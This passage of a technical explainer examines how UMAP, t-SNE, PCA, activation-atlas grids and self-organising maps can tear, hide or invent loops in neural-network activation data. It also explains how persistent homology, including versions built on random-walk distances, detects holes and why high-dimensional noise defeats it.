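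An informative start does not guarantee that a loop survives. A PCA start has the same weakness as a PCA map: if the loop lies in the second and third components, its two halves begin on top of each other. A spectral start can fail in a similar way. Suppose the data form a cylinder, as they might if one quantity runs in a circle and another runs along a line. Let the distance around the cylinder be C and its length be L, and suppose the points cover it evenly. The slowest-changing coordinates then depend on its proportions:

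| Length of the cylinder | First two spectral coordinates | How the loop appears at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Less than C/2 | Both run around the cylinder | As an open ring |
| Between C/2 and C | One runs along it, one around it | Edge-on |
| More than C | Both run along it | Not at all |

The neighbour graph may also have no ring to begin with. If the seven weekdays form seven tight, well-separated clumps of 1,000 points each and k = 15, every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own day, so the graph splits into seven disconnected pieces. The graph then doesn't record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and any correct order on the page has to come from the starting positions. McInnes and colleagues warn that small values of k tend to break the data into many pieces and that the spectral start then needs care.

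If a gap in a ring moves or closes when users rerun UMAP from different starting positions, the gap is probably not in the data. They can choose a spectral, random or PCA start, or supply their own positions, according to the *UMAP API Guide* for umap-learn, the standard software.

### Where a layout jumps

A tear is easier to study if we know where the map would send points that lie between the observed ones. t-SNE and UMAP have no formula for this, so Liu and colleagues freeze a finished layout, add one new point x to the original data, and find the position on the page that gives x the best score. Repeating this for every possible x turns the layout into a map of the whole space. The method assumes that adding one point barely moves the others. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting single points, which changed the layout by about 3 to 7 per cent.

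They then applied t-SNE to 500 points from two overlapping clouds, and it drew them as two clearly separate clusters. They moved a new point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Close to halfway, moving it by one hundredth of the distance made its position on the page jump from one cluster to the other. The score had two separate low points, one in each cluster, and the jump happened when the second became lower than the first.

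The same jump can split a connected shape. When t-SNE laid out 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, it broke the smooth sheet into two pieces, and the points most sensitive to small changes lay exactly along the break. It could falsely break a loop in a similar way, especially where the loop has few points.

Liu and colleagues describe a second kind of jump, which occurs when the perplexity is too small. The score then has many small dips where points get stuck, and the layout breaks into little clusters at arbitrary places. Raising the perplexity usually reduces these breaks, but too high a value can merge real clusters and erase fine structure.

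They also tested activation vectors from ResNet-18, an image network, using pictures of everyday objects it had learned to recognise and of textures it had not seen. On the t-SNE map, some of the textures landed inside neat clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In activation space, these misplaced textures resembled both kinds of picture, but the jump hid this on the map. A score based on the jumps identified the misplaced textures moderately well. Given one misplaced texture and one correctly placed picture, it rated the texture as more likely to be misplaced about 75 per cent of the time.

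### Tears where there is plenty of room

A sphere or a torus has to tear or collapse on a flat page, but both fit in three dimensions. If having too few dimensions were the only cause of tearing, a three-dimensional UMAP layout should keep them whole.

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) tried this with clean data and k = 15 in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. UMAP broke up the surface of the sphere. The void inside was still detectable, but the cracks added many false loops. UMAP fragmented the surface of the torus so badly that the void disappeared and only one of the torus's two loops stood out clearly. The other was hard to distinguish from false loops of similar size.

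They also tested a loop shaped like the outline of a pair of glasses, with two wide rings joined by a narrow bridge. This shape fits on a flat page, yet UMAP left a gap in it even in three dimensions. The most prominent loop in the result was a false one that cut across the bridge, and the real loop came second.

Using more neighbours per point or adding noise to the data helped with the glasses but not with the torus. Layouts in five and ten dimensions brought few consistent improvements. Damrich and colleagues suggest that the tears may come from UMAP's tendency to break up continuous shapes and from the heavy-tailed function it uses for distances in the layout. The experiment covers only a few artificial shapes, but it shows that adding dimensions does not reliably repair the tears.

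### Loops that are not in the data

Projections can also create false loops. Those in UMAP's map of the sphere appear because UMAP tears the surface, and every crack in a surface has a closed path around it. PCA creates false loops by collapsing the data.

Imagine a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions, where each point is a small random step from the last. The path has two ends and does not return to its start. PCA nevertheless turns it into smooth waves. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, the coordinate on component number k closely follows

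cos(πkt) / k

The first component accounts for about 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. Plotting the first two components gives an arch. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself, because the points one sixth and five sixths of the way along the walk land in the same place. The part of the curve between those points forms a loop that is not in the data. A researcher who looks beyond the first component for a hidden ring could easily find this false loop instead.

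Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on work by Shinn, who called such artefacts "phantom oscillations" and showed that smooth data can produce them without containing any oscillation. The risk is greatest for measurements in a sequence, where each resembles the last. A real cycle can produce a similar picture, so the curve alone does not show whether the data contain one. One test is to measure the distance in the original space between points that meet on the page. In the random walk, the two points at the crossing are far apart in that space.

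Neighbour-based methods also produce patterns from noise. McInnes and colleagues show that when points are sampled at random from a solid cube, UMAP with a small k turns chance variation in the sample into apparent fine structure.

### What neighbour maps do well

t-SNE and UMAP were built to show which points are neighbours, and they do this well. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets of text, cells and human genomes. t-SNE kept local neighbourhoods best, while PCA and a method that tries to preserve every distance kept the overall arrangement best.

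Giving up large distances makes sense for high-dimensional data, where the distances between points tend to be nearly equal and no flat layout can reproduce them. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the distance-preserving method gave a fuzzy picture with no useful structure, while t-SNE and UMAP grouped the paragraphs into recognisable topics. Their preference for clusters is a drawback when the data are continuous. For cells sampled throughout their development, spectral methods showed a continuous path from early to late stages, while t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters.

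De Bodt and colleagues defend flat maps as tools for exploration, like microscopes or telescopes. A map can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for, such as mislabelled data or an unexpected group, which researchers can then test by other means. On this view, a ring in a map is a reason to look for a loop in activation space, but a missing ring is weak evidence that there is no loop.

t-SNE and UMAP often draw a simple ring correctly if they start from a suitable initial layout, even when the data are noisy and high-dimensional. Damrich and colleagues placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. Both methods drew the loop, although persistent homology based on ordinary straight-line distances failed to detect it.

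## What happens to a hole when the map is cut into a grid?

A layout of a million activation vectors is hard to read, even if it shows every loop correctly, because the dots overlap and don't show what the network responded to. Some researchers therefore lay a grid over the layout and show one picture in each cell. The grid makes the map readable, but it can remove a hole that the layout had kept.

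### How an activation atlas works

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, the activation atlas, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They built it for InceptionV1, a network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2014.

1. They ran one million random images from the training data through the network. InceptionV1 applies the same units to hundreds of overlapping patches of an image, so they picked one patch at random from each image and kept its activation vector at the chosen layer.
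2. They used UMAP to give each vector a position on the page.
3. They drew a grid over the layout and averaged the original, high-dimensional vectors of the points in each cell.
4. For each average, a program synthesised an image that makes the network respond in a similar way.
5. They put each image in its cell, and could draw it larger where the cell held more activations.

In the fourth step, the program repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a score. If v is the cell's average and h is the network's activation vector for the image, the score is

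(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them, so it puts extra weight on matching the direction of v. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) restates the method for a grid of g × g cells and adds that the program improves the pictures by shifting, rescaling and rotating the image at every step.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then legs, bare ground, beaches and water. An atlas that compared grey whales with great white sharks contained an image resembling a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried dozens of such patches on thousands of images, and about two in five images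 switched to the intended class. This is good evidence that single cells can show something real about a network, but it does not test the overall shape of the map.

### Atlases since 2019

Researchers still make atlases; Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) made them for single features of InceptionV1 in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. From 100,000 images, they kept the 10,000 that most strongly excited or inhibited each feature. For each image, they computed how much each unit in an earlier layer raised or lowered the feature's activation. They then mapped these lists of contributions with UMAP and averaged the lists within each grid cell.

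In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (September 2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues applied the method to UNI, a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) trained on microscope images of tissue. They used t-SNE for the layout, with a 10 × 10 grid for nine types of colorectal tissue and a 20 × 20 grid for cancers. Four pathologists then independently labelled the synthesised tissue images. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

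Gustav and colleagues considered UMAP but found that it left larger empty regions, which made gradual transitions harder to see. That is a sensible reason to prefer t-SNE for browsing. But someone looking for holes needs to see the empty regions, and choosing a layout because it makes them smaller could hide a real hole.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also uses a grid, but for language models. It arranges SAE features by the angles between their directions and shows how densely they fill each part of the map, rather than synthesising images.

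### The grid keeps the layout's mistakes

If UMAP tears a ring, the two torn ends land in distant cells, and nothing in the atlas marks them as neighbours. If UMAP collapses a ring, activations from opposite sides share a cell. The grid cannot correct either error because it assigns points to cells by their positions in the layout.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) criticise the atlas because it averages vectors in neighbourhoods that the layout may have distorted. They instead build a Mapper graph from clusters formed in the original activation space.

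An uneven layout also leaves most grid cells with little or no data. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows six UMAP runs on activations from the language model LLaMa. In one run, distant outliers squeezed the main cluster into a small part of the plot, so an evenly spaced grid would have put most of the data into a few cells. UMAP gave very stable pictures for GPT-2.

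Carter and colleagues traced paths across their atlas, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs and one where the number of people in the picture seemed to grow. They caution that they drew these paths on the finished flat layout and do not know how the paths run through activation space. A path that looks smooth on the atlas may cross a hole, or jump between distant regions that UMAP placed side by side.

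### Cells that are too large

A grid can also lose a hole that is present in the layout. Suppose the layout contains a circle of radius 1, and a square grid just covers it. With 3 × 3 cells, the corners of the middle cell are only 0.47 from the centre, so the circle misses that cell. The other eight cells are occupied and surround it, so the hole is still visible. With 2 × 2 cells, each cell contains a quarter of the circle, so the occupied cells form a solid square. β1 drops from 1 to 0, even though the points haven't moved.

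The position of the grid matters too. If we keep the larger cells but shift the lines by half a cell, one cell is centred in the circle. Its corners are 0.71 from the centre, so it is empty and the hole reappears. For a round hole of radius r, cells narrower than 0.71r always leave at least one empty cell inside it, and cells wider than 1.41r never do. Between those widths, the result depends on where the lines fall.

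Very small cells cause the opposite problem. If 10,000 points land at random on a solid square divided into 50 × 50 cells, each cell holds four points on average, but about 46 of the 2,500 cells are empty by chance, and a reader could mistake them for holes. More data helps, and Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough for an atlas. But an atlas shows only activations from the images used to make it, so a large gap may just mean that no images of that kind were included.

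Carter and colleagues call the choice of grid size somewhat arbitrary and compare it to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram. They warn that a bad choice can hide important features in the averages. In some of their interactive atlases, the cells get smaller as the user zooms in, which lets a reader check whether a hole appears at a finer scale.

Blurring a map has much the same effect as enlarging its cells. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* counts features on a 300 × 300 grid, then smooths the counts with a bell curve whose standard deviation is four cells. This turns any thin, evenly filled ring with a radius below about 5.7 cells (4√2) into a spot that is brightest in the middle. At a radius of 8 cells, a dip remains, but the centre appears about four fifths as bright as the ring, partly because the program plots the square root of the density. Only small holes are at risk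 here, since a ring 11 cells across spans less than 4 per cent of the map's width.

### Averages that land in the hole

Suppose the layout collapses a circle so that the opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) fall in the same cell. Their average is (0, 0), the centre of the hole. The atlas then shows an image of a state that none of the sampled inputs produced.

The damage depends on how much of the circle shares a cell. On a circle of radius 1, the average of an evenly covered arc lies sin(α)/α from the centre, where α is half the arc's angle in radians. For a quarter of the circle this distance is 0.90, so the 2 × 2 grid hides the hole but its four averages are still close to the data. For half the circle it is 0.64, and for the whole circle it is 0. If a layout shows the circle edge-on, every cell away from the two ends contains a piece of the near side and the matching piece of the far side.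 All these averages lie on a straight line through the hole, and the atlas would show them as a smooth series of images.

Such an image can look convincing. Suppose a network represents the angles of edges, from 0 to 180 degrees, as a full circle centred on the origin, and a cell mixes equal numbers of edges at 0 and 45 degrees. The average activation points in the direction for an edge at 22.5 degrees, but is only 0.71 times as long. Because the score gives more weight to direction than to length, the program would probably synthesise a clear edge at 22.5 degrees, although the cell contains no such edge.

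Edges at 0 and 90 degrees are opposite each other on the circle, so they cancel out when averaged. In a real network, the circle may be offset from the origin, and the average would then equal the offset. For instance, (1, 0, 5) and (−1, 0, 5) average to (0, 0, 5). The image would show only what the two inputs have in common.

For example, Lee and colleagues collected high-contrast patches from photographs. On a flat map of the patches' brightness gradients, light bars and dark bars both fall at the centre. A grid cell containing equal numbers of each would average to an even grey, which is unlike any of the patches.

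One test for this is whether vectors that share a cell are much further apart than near neighbours in activation space usually are. This is better than checking whether the cell's average is far from every vector in the cell, which is normal in high dimensions even without a hole. For example, if 1,000 vectors with 512 coordinates differ from a common centre only by random noise of size 0.1 in each coordinate, each vector is about 2.3 from the centre, while their average is only about 0.07 from it.

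Another precaution is to show a real input. *Deep learning prediction of BRAF-RAS gene expression signature*, a study of thyroid tumours, makes "mosaic maps" by laying a 50 × 50 grid over a UMAP layout. Each occupied cell shows the piece of tissue whose activation vector is nearest the centre of the vectors in that cell. This avoids picturing a state with no data, but if a cell contains points from two sides of a loop, the reader sees only one side.

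Gustav and colleagues keep more information about what went into each average. They record how many patches of each tissue type a cell contains, and they use the individual vectors to calculate how strongly the cell supports each type. With these records, a reader can detect a cell that mixes different tissues, but not one that mixes opposite sides of a loop within one tissue type.

### The case for using a grid anyway

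An alternative to the grid is to cluster the vectors in activation space and show the average of each cluster. Carter and colleagues tried three clustering methods: k-means, a variant of it based on angles, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. They acknowledge that the centre of a cluster is close to real activations by construction, while the average of a grid cell may not be. But they judged the images made from clusters worse and harder to interpret. A grid also lets a user zoom in while everything stays in place, which they needed for an interactive atlas. They left the choice between grids and clusters open.

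Their preference is reasonable for a browsing tool, but it is based on how the images looked, and a clear image can still be an average of unlike things. Clustering can have the same problem. If k-means divides a circle of radius 1 into two groups, each group is a half circle whose average lies inside the hole, 0.64 from the centre.

### Grids without empty cells

An atlas leaves a cell blank when no activations fall in it, but some other grids fill every cell. To make an image grid, for example, a program can start from a t-SNE layout of images and move each one to its own cell in a rectangle, keeping the moves as short as possible. The filled rectangle is one piece with no holes, so its Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0) whatever the shape of the data.

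Suppose 16 pictures form a ring and the program arranges them in a 4 × 4 grid. The ring has 16 pairs of neighbours, but the grid has 24 pairs of cells that share a side, so at least eight of those pairs contain pictures that are not neighbours on the ring. A winding path through the grid can keep all the true neighbours together, but a reader cannot tell those 16 pairs from the other eight.

The self-organising map fills its grid in a different way. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the early 1980s, and Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, explains its main idea. The user sets up a regular lattice of nodes, and each node has a model vector with as many coordinates as the data. For each data point, the program finds the node with the most similar model, then moves that model and those of nearby nodes towards the point. A common rule makes the size of the move proportional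 to

exp(−r² / 2σ²)

where r is the distance on the lattice from the winning node and σ shrinks as training goes on. In the end, neighbouring nodes have similar models.

Every node has a model, even if no data point is closest to it. If a 3 × 3 lattice settles symmetrically over a circle of data, eight nodes divide the circle among them. Data on all sides pull equally on the ninth node, so it ends up in the hole, at the circle's center (0, 0).

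*The forbidden region self-organizing map neural network* describes models in regions where data cannot exist as meaningless, and presents a version of the self-organizing map that keeps models out of those regions. The user has to specify the regions in advance, so the method cannot find holes that are not already known.

Users of self-organising maps look for gaps by colouring each node by the average distance between its model and those of adjacent nodes, producing a U-matrix. *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources* (2026) does this for detections from the Chandra space telescope. Away from the margins, every cell held between 10 and 30 detections, so the counts showed no empty region. But the U-matrix showed a large area in the lower left where neighbouring models were far apart. Such an area could be a hole, a boundary between two clusters or a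 thinly populated stretch, and the colours alone do not distinguish between them.

### Lattices that wrap around

Joining the opposite sides of a rectangular lattice removes its edges and gives a torus, on which nodes in the last column are neighbours of nodes in the first. A loop can then run all the way round without a break. The map still looks like a rectangle on paper, but repeating it side by side shows how it continues.

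Celińska-Kopczyńska and Kopczyński (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Self-Organizing Maps*, tested how much the choice of surface matters. They divided 16 closed surfaces, including spheres, tori and a Klein bottle, into roughly 500 tiles each, and placed the tiles as data points in a higher-dimensional space. For each surface's data, they trained self-organising maps using each of the 16 surfaces as the lattice, with 100 runs per pair. They counted an error when an empty tile lay directly between occupied ones, which suggests a tear.

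When the lattice matched the data, 94.3 per cent of runs had no such errors, compared with only about 2 per cent when it didn't match. Over all 25,600 runs, the figure was 8.1 per cent. In one mismatched run, the data from a sphere opened at both poles and stretched into a tube, leaving an empty band on the torus. Some runs failed even between two tori of different proportions. In one of these, the data split into two halves, one of them a mirror image of what it should have been.

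These data were clean and covered each surface evenly, so 94.3 per cent is probably optimistic for real activations. Celińska-Kopczyńska and Kopczyński also point out that users usually do not know the true shape of their data. A user could try several lattices and choose the one with the fewest empty tiles, but with real data, tiles may be empty because some regions have few points.

UMAP can also use curved surfaces. Its tutorial *Embedding to non-Euclidean spaces* explains how to replace the flat page with a sphere or a torus. In each of the torus's two directions, UMAP measures the distance between two points both ways around and uses the shorter one. The tutorial's example spreads handwritten digits over a torus, even though nothing suggests that digits have that shape. The torus has two loops whatever the data, so placing the digits on it is not evidence that they form a loop.

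## How does persistent homology find a hole without a picture, and when does noise defeat it?

Persistent homology works directly from the distances between points in activation space, so it avoids the tearing and collapsing that a flat layout can cause. But noise can make those distances almost useless.

### Growing a shape from distances

Most programs use the Vietoris–Rips construction, the same rule that turned the twelve points of the clock face into a ring. It joins any two points that are at most r apart and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. When looking for voids, programs also fill in every tetrahedron whose six edges are present. As r grows from zero, they record the value of r at which each hole appears (its birth) and the value at which it fills up (its death).

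Edges and triangles never disappear as r grows, so the program can follow a hole from one value of r to the next.

Seven points equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, like an idealised ring of weekdays, have only three different distances between them. Two points k places apart are at a distance of 2 sin(πk/7), which is 0.868, 1.564 and 1.950 for k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Distance r | Joined points | Betti numbers |
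|---|---|---|
| Below 0.868 | None | (7, 0, 0) |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | Neighbours | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | Points up to two places apart | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1.950 and above | All | (1, 0, 0) |

At 1.564, seven triangles appear, but each joins three consecutive days along the rim, so the middle stays open. At 1.950, triangles such as Monday–Wednesday–Friday stretch across the middle and fill it. The loop's birth is therefore 0.868, its death is 1.950, and its persistence is the difference, 1.082.

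A program finds this without a picture of the ring. It adds the edges and triangles one at a time, in order of the distance at which they appear. A new edge either connects two separate pieces or closes a loop. A new triangle either fills a loop or completes the surface of a void. If a triangle could fill any of several loops, the program counts the most recent one as filled. The seven points have 21 edges, of which six connect pieces and 15 close loops. Fourteen of these loops fill at the same distance at which they appear, and the other, the ring, lasts longer.

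Some authors describe the construction as growing a ball around each point. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so births and deaths measured by radius are half as large as those measured by distance. A stricter version, the Čech construction, fills a triangle only when its three balls share a point. The Vietoris–Rips version is faster because it checks only pairs (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024, *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*). It also needs only a table of distances, so a researcher can replace straight-line distances with another kind.

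### Reading the result

A barcode shows each hole as a bar running from its birth to its death. A persistence diagram shows it as a dot, with the birth on the horizontal axis and the death on the vertical one. Every dot lies above the diagonal, and dots further from the diagonal represent holes that last longer.

*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* uses persistence-based "ring scores" to look for loops in a language model's features. It introduces the method with 20 points sampled from a circle of radius 1. The loop appears at a distance of 0.85 and disappears at 1.79. Evenly spaced points would form a loop at 0.31, but uneven sampling leaves wider gaps, and the loop cannot appear until the widest gap closes.

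Real data usually produce many dots near the diagonal, from small accidental gaps, and perhaps a few far above it. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) warns that persistence alone does not show which dots are real features and which are noise. For example, a small but real ring next to a much larger one produces a dot near the diagonal.

The software can also return a representative cycle, which is a closed path of edges around a hole. The path shows which data points surround the hole, but it is not unique. When r is 1.6, a path through all seven days and the shorter path Monday–Wednesday–Friday–Sunday–Monday go around the same hole. Damrich and colleagues still found it important to inspect these paths, because some of the most persistent loops in real data followed routes that made little sense.

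### Small shifts and stray points

Persistent homology is popular partly because small movements of the points cannot change its result much. If no point moves by more than ε, no distance changes by more than 2ε, so every edge and triangle appears at most 2ε earlier or later. The birth and death of a lasting hole each shift by at most 2ε, so only holes with a persistence of 4ε or less can vanish. For the ring of seven days, moving every point by up to 0.27 cannot destroy the loop.

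*Persistence Meets Resistance* (Kolbe and Mayr, 2026) gives a more general form of this stability theorem. The two point clouds may have different numbers of points, as long as every point in each cloud lies within ε of some point in the other.

One stray point can violate this condition. Suppose we add an eighth point at the centre of the ring, at a distance of 1 from each of the others. When r reaches 1, the new point connects to all seven days, and the resulting triangles fill the whole disc. The loop's death drops from 1.950 to 1, and its persistence from 1.082 to 0.132.

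*Robustness of Persistent Topological Features and Minimum Homological Cuts* (2026) notes that a single outlier can change a barcode by an arbitrarily large amount. It proposes calling a hole robust if it still exists after any k points are removed. The ring of seven days keeps its hole after any one day is removed, since the remaining six points still form a loop between 1.564 and 1.950. If two neighbouring days are removed, no loop forms, because the gap closes only at 1.950, when everything fills up.

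Another approach gives unusual points less influence on the growing shape. *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* (2026) used it to recover all seven loops from seven circles packed together in the plane, even at a contamination level of 0.385. This approach addresses points in the wrong places, but not small errors in thousands of coordinates, which cause a different problem.

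### The cost of the computation

A cloud of 1,000 points has about 166 million possible triangles and 41 billion possible tetrahedra. In the worst case, computing time grows with the sixth power of the number of points for loops and the ninth power for voids. Programs usually run much faster than this, but finding voids is still slow. In timings by Damrich and colleagues, finding loops took about 12 seconds for 1,000 points on a circle and 117 seconds for 2,000. Finding the void in 1,000 points on a sphere took 78 minutes on average, and the time varied widely between runs.

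Researchers therefore often analyse a sample of a large point cloud. By the stability theorem, sampling changes the barcode only slightly if every omitted point is close to a kept one. Kolbe and Mayr use this idea to approximate a barcode in time proportional to the number of points, if the data have a limited diameter and a low "doubling dimension". The doubling dimension is the smallest number δ such that 2^δ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Kolbe and Mayr also prove that when it is not low, a close approximation is at least as hard as computing the rank of a matrix, so a comparably fast method probably does not exist.

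The worst case is a cloud in which all the points are about equally far apart. A ball of half the size then contains only one point, so covering 1,000 points takes 1,000 balls. Noise in many dimensions makes the distances between points more equal.

### Why noise hides a circle in 50 dimensions

Ordinary persistent homology fails on the noisy circle in 50 dimensions, even though UMAP and t-SNE can draw it. The noise of 0.25 in each coordinate is small compared with the circle's radius of 1, but it adds up across the coordinates.

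Take two points and consider only their noise. In each coordinate, the difference between their errors has a variance of 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. Adding this over 50 coordinates gives an average squared distance of 6.25, so the two noise vectors lie about

0.25 × √100 = 2.5

apart. This is more than the circle's diameter of 2.

Most of the noise is at right angles to the circle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the observed distance between two points is roughly √(s² + 6.25), where s is their true distance.

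| Position on the circle | True distance | Typical noisy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 0 | 2.50 |
| A quarter of the way round | 1.41 | 2.87 |
| A third of the way round | 1.73 | 3.04 |
| Opposite | 2 | 3.20 |

Opposite points are now only 28 per cent further apart than immediate neighbours. Without noise, a loop of 1,000 points appears almost at once and fills in at a distance of 1.73, when points a third of the way round are joined. With the typical noisy distances, the loop appears at about 2.5 and fills in at about 3.04, so its persistence falls from about 1.73 to 0.54. Individual distances also vary by 0.25 to 0.3 either way, which reduces the true loop's persistence further and creates so many false loops that the true one can't be told apart from them.

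The result is consistent with the stability theorem. A typical noise vector has length 0.25 × √50, or about 1.77, so each point has moved further than the circle's radius, and the theorem guarantees nothing useful for movements this large.

Damrich and colleagues found that the cause of failure changes with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, noise moves some points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills in early. In 20 dimensions, the loop appears later because neighbours are further apart. In 50 dimensions, the middle is empty, but the loop both appears and fills in later, and it can't be distinguished from the false ones. With noise fixed at 0.25, they found no persistent loop above about 30 dimensions.

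Activation spaces have many more dimensions than this. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, noise of 0.028 per coordinate would put two noise vectors 2.5 apart. So a circle that looks clean in any one coordinate can still have badly distorted distances between its points. The 2.5 figure is only an illustration, because real activations need not have equal, independent noise in every coordinate.

UMAP and t-SNE succeed here, and do better than persistent homology, because they depend mainly on which points are nearest and only a little on how much nearer they are. A point's neighbours on the circle are typically 2.5 away and the opposite points 3.2 away, so most of its nearest points still come from its own side.

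In one run by Damrich and colleagues, t-SNE tore the noisy circle apart. With a very low perplexity, t-SNE also put spurious bends in a noiseless circle, and some of these bends created false loops. Adding noise removed the bends.

### Distances from random walks

Damrich and colleagues combine the two approaches. They build a neighbour graph, measure distances along it, and apply persistent homology to those distances. Because they don't use a layout, the method can still detect voids and tori.

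Some methods measure the distance between two points using random walks on the graph, in which a walker repeatedly moves to a random neighbour of its current point. The length of the shortest path is a more obvious choice, but it is fragile because one mistaken edge across the circle creates a short cut for the points at its ends and everything near them.

The first of these is effective resistance. Let H(i→j) be the average number of steps a walker takes to get from point i to point j, and let vol(G) be the total number of neighbours, added up over all points. Then

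R(i, j) = (H(i→j) + H(j→i)) / vol(G)

The name comes from electricity. If every edge were a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm, R would be the resistance between i and j.

In a large graph, R has a flaw. It is close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of i, so it mostly measures how many neighbours the two points have and hardly depends on where they are. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version:

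R(i, j) − 1/dᵢ − 1/dⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ / (dᵢdⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins the two points and 0 if not. The correction is essential because the uncorrected version failed on the noisy circle at very low noise levels.

The second is diffusion distance. Let Pᵗ(i, k) be the probability that a walker starting at i is at point k after t steps. The diffusion distance compares the probabilities for two starting points:

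Dₜ(i, j) = √( vol(G) × Σₖ (Pᵗ(i, k) − Pᵗ(j, k))² / dₖ )

Under diffusion distance, two points are close if random walks of t steps starting from them end up in much the same places. The user has to choose t. Effective resistance avoids this choice because its corrected version sums squared diffusion distances over all values of t except the very smallest.

Neither measure always behaves like an ordinary distance. In a chain of three points, the corrected resistance between the two ends is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, although they are different points. The Vietoris–Rips construction can still be built, because it only needs a number for each pair of points.

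### Why one stray edge does little damage

Effective resistance is robust to mistakes in the graph because a stray edge acts like one extra wire, of resistance 1, in parallel with the existing routes between its ends. The edge changes the uncorrected resistance between those points from R to R/(1 + R). If many routes already connect them and R is 0.5, the resistance falls to 0.33, while the shortest path might fall from 30 steps to one.

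The protection depends on having many routes between points. In a bare ring of 1,000 points, each joined only to its two neighbours, the resistance between opposite points is 250 ohms. A single stray edge between those two points reduces it to just under 1 ohm, so the edge distorts resistance as badly as it distorts the shortest path. Joining each point to more neighbours thickens the ring and makes one stray edge matter less.

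Damrich and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 1,000 points from a noisy circle in the plane, with 15 neighbours each. Adding ten random edges badly distorted the shortest-path distances, but effective resistance still increased smoothly from one side of the circle to the other.

### How well the remedy works

They then compared 12 alternative distances with straight-line distance on five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, the outline of a pair of glasses, a sphere and a torus. Each had 1,000 points in up to 50 dimensions, with noise of up to 0.35 per coordinate. To score a result with m true holes, they ranked all the holes by persistence and calculated

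s = (pₘ − pₘ₊₁) / pₘ

where pₘ is the persistence of the mth hole on the list. A score near 1 means that the m longest-lasting holes stand far above the rest. The score alone does not show that these are the right holes.

On the circle in 50 dimensions, the score for straight-line distance fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2, while the scores for random-walk distances stayed nearly perfect up to 0.3. Random-walk distances also did best on the linked circles, the glasses and the sphere. The researchers checked for false alarms by looking for loops on the sphere, which has none, and no method found a persistent one.

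The torus's two loops were harder to find. With 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance, and diffusion distance did worse. The loop around the tube depends on finer patterns in the neighbour graph, which long random walks smooth away. With 5,000 points, effective resistance and diffusion distance both outperformed the other distances, so finding a torus in real data may require a large sample.

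In tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, the random-walk distances worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance, but they also eventually failed. The tested range includes the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3.1-8B activation vector. No one has yet proved how much noise these distances can withstand.

The researchers compared each method at its best settings, which they could select because they knew the right answer. This probably does not explain why effective resistance did better, since they tried only two settings for it and 24 for one of its competitors, and its results changed little with the number of neighbours in further tests.

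Another safeguard is to resample the data and keep only the loops that reappear. On the 50-dimensional circle, this failed with straight-line distance, where the loop that reappeared most strongly was false at every noise level above 0.1. With diffusion distance, the true loop reappeared in all three resamples at noise levels up to 0.3.

### Loops in cells and in image embeddings

Damrich and colleagues also tested the distances on six data sets that record gene activity in single cells. After the usual preprocessing, each cell is a point with 10 to 5,156 coordinates. Biologists already know that these data contain cycles, mostly because cells switch genes on and off as they grow and divide.

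The malaria data set has 1,787 cells and two expected loops, one for the parasite's multiplication in red blood cells and one for its passage between mosquitoes and their hosts. Persistent homology did not identify both loops with a standard correlation distance, but it did with effective resistance and with diffusion distance. Both scored above 0.9, meaning the third most persistent loop had less than a tenth of the persistence of the second. Across all six data sets, these two random-walk distances had the highest scores. Applying persistent homology to a finished t-SNE or UMAP layout came next on average, ahead of the conventional approach.

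In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues apply persistent homology with random-walk distances to the outputs of neural networks. They combine several networks to place 1.1 million images of skin conditions in a shared space. Images of nail disease surround the most persistent hole they report. They conclude that public collections lack variety in nail conditions, which agrees with a separate count of the image labels.

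The hole is weaker evidence of missing data than the count is. A hole can mean that nobody has collected certain images, or that no such images exist. A ring of weekdays has an empty middle even when the sample is complete, because there is no eighth day to put there.

### When extra dimensions hurt and when they help

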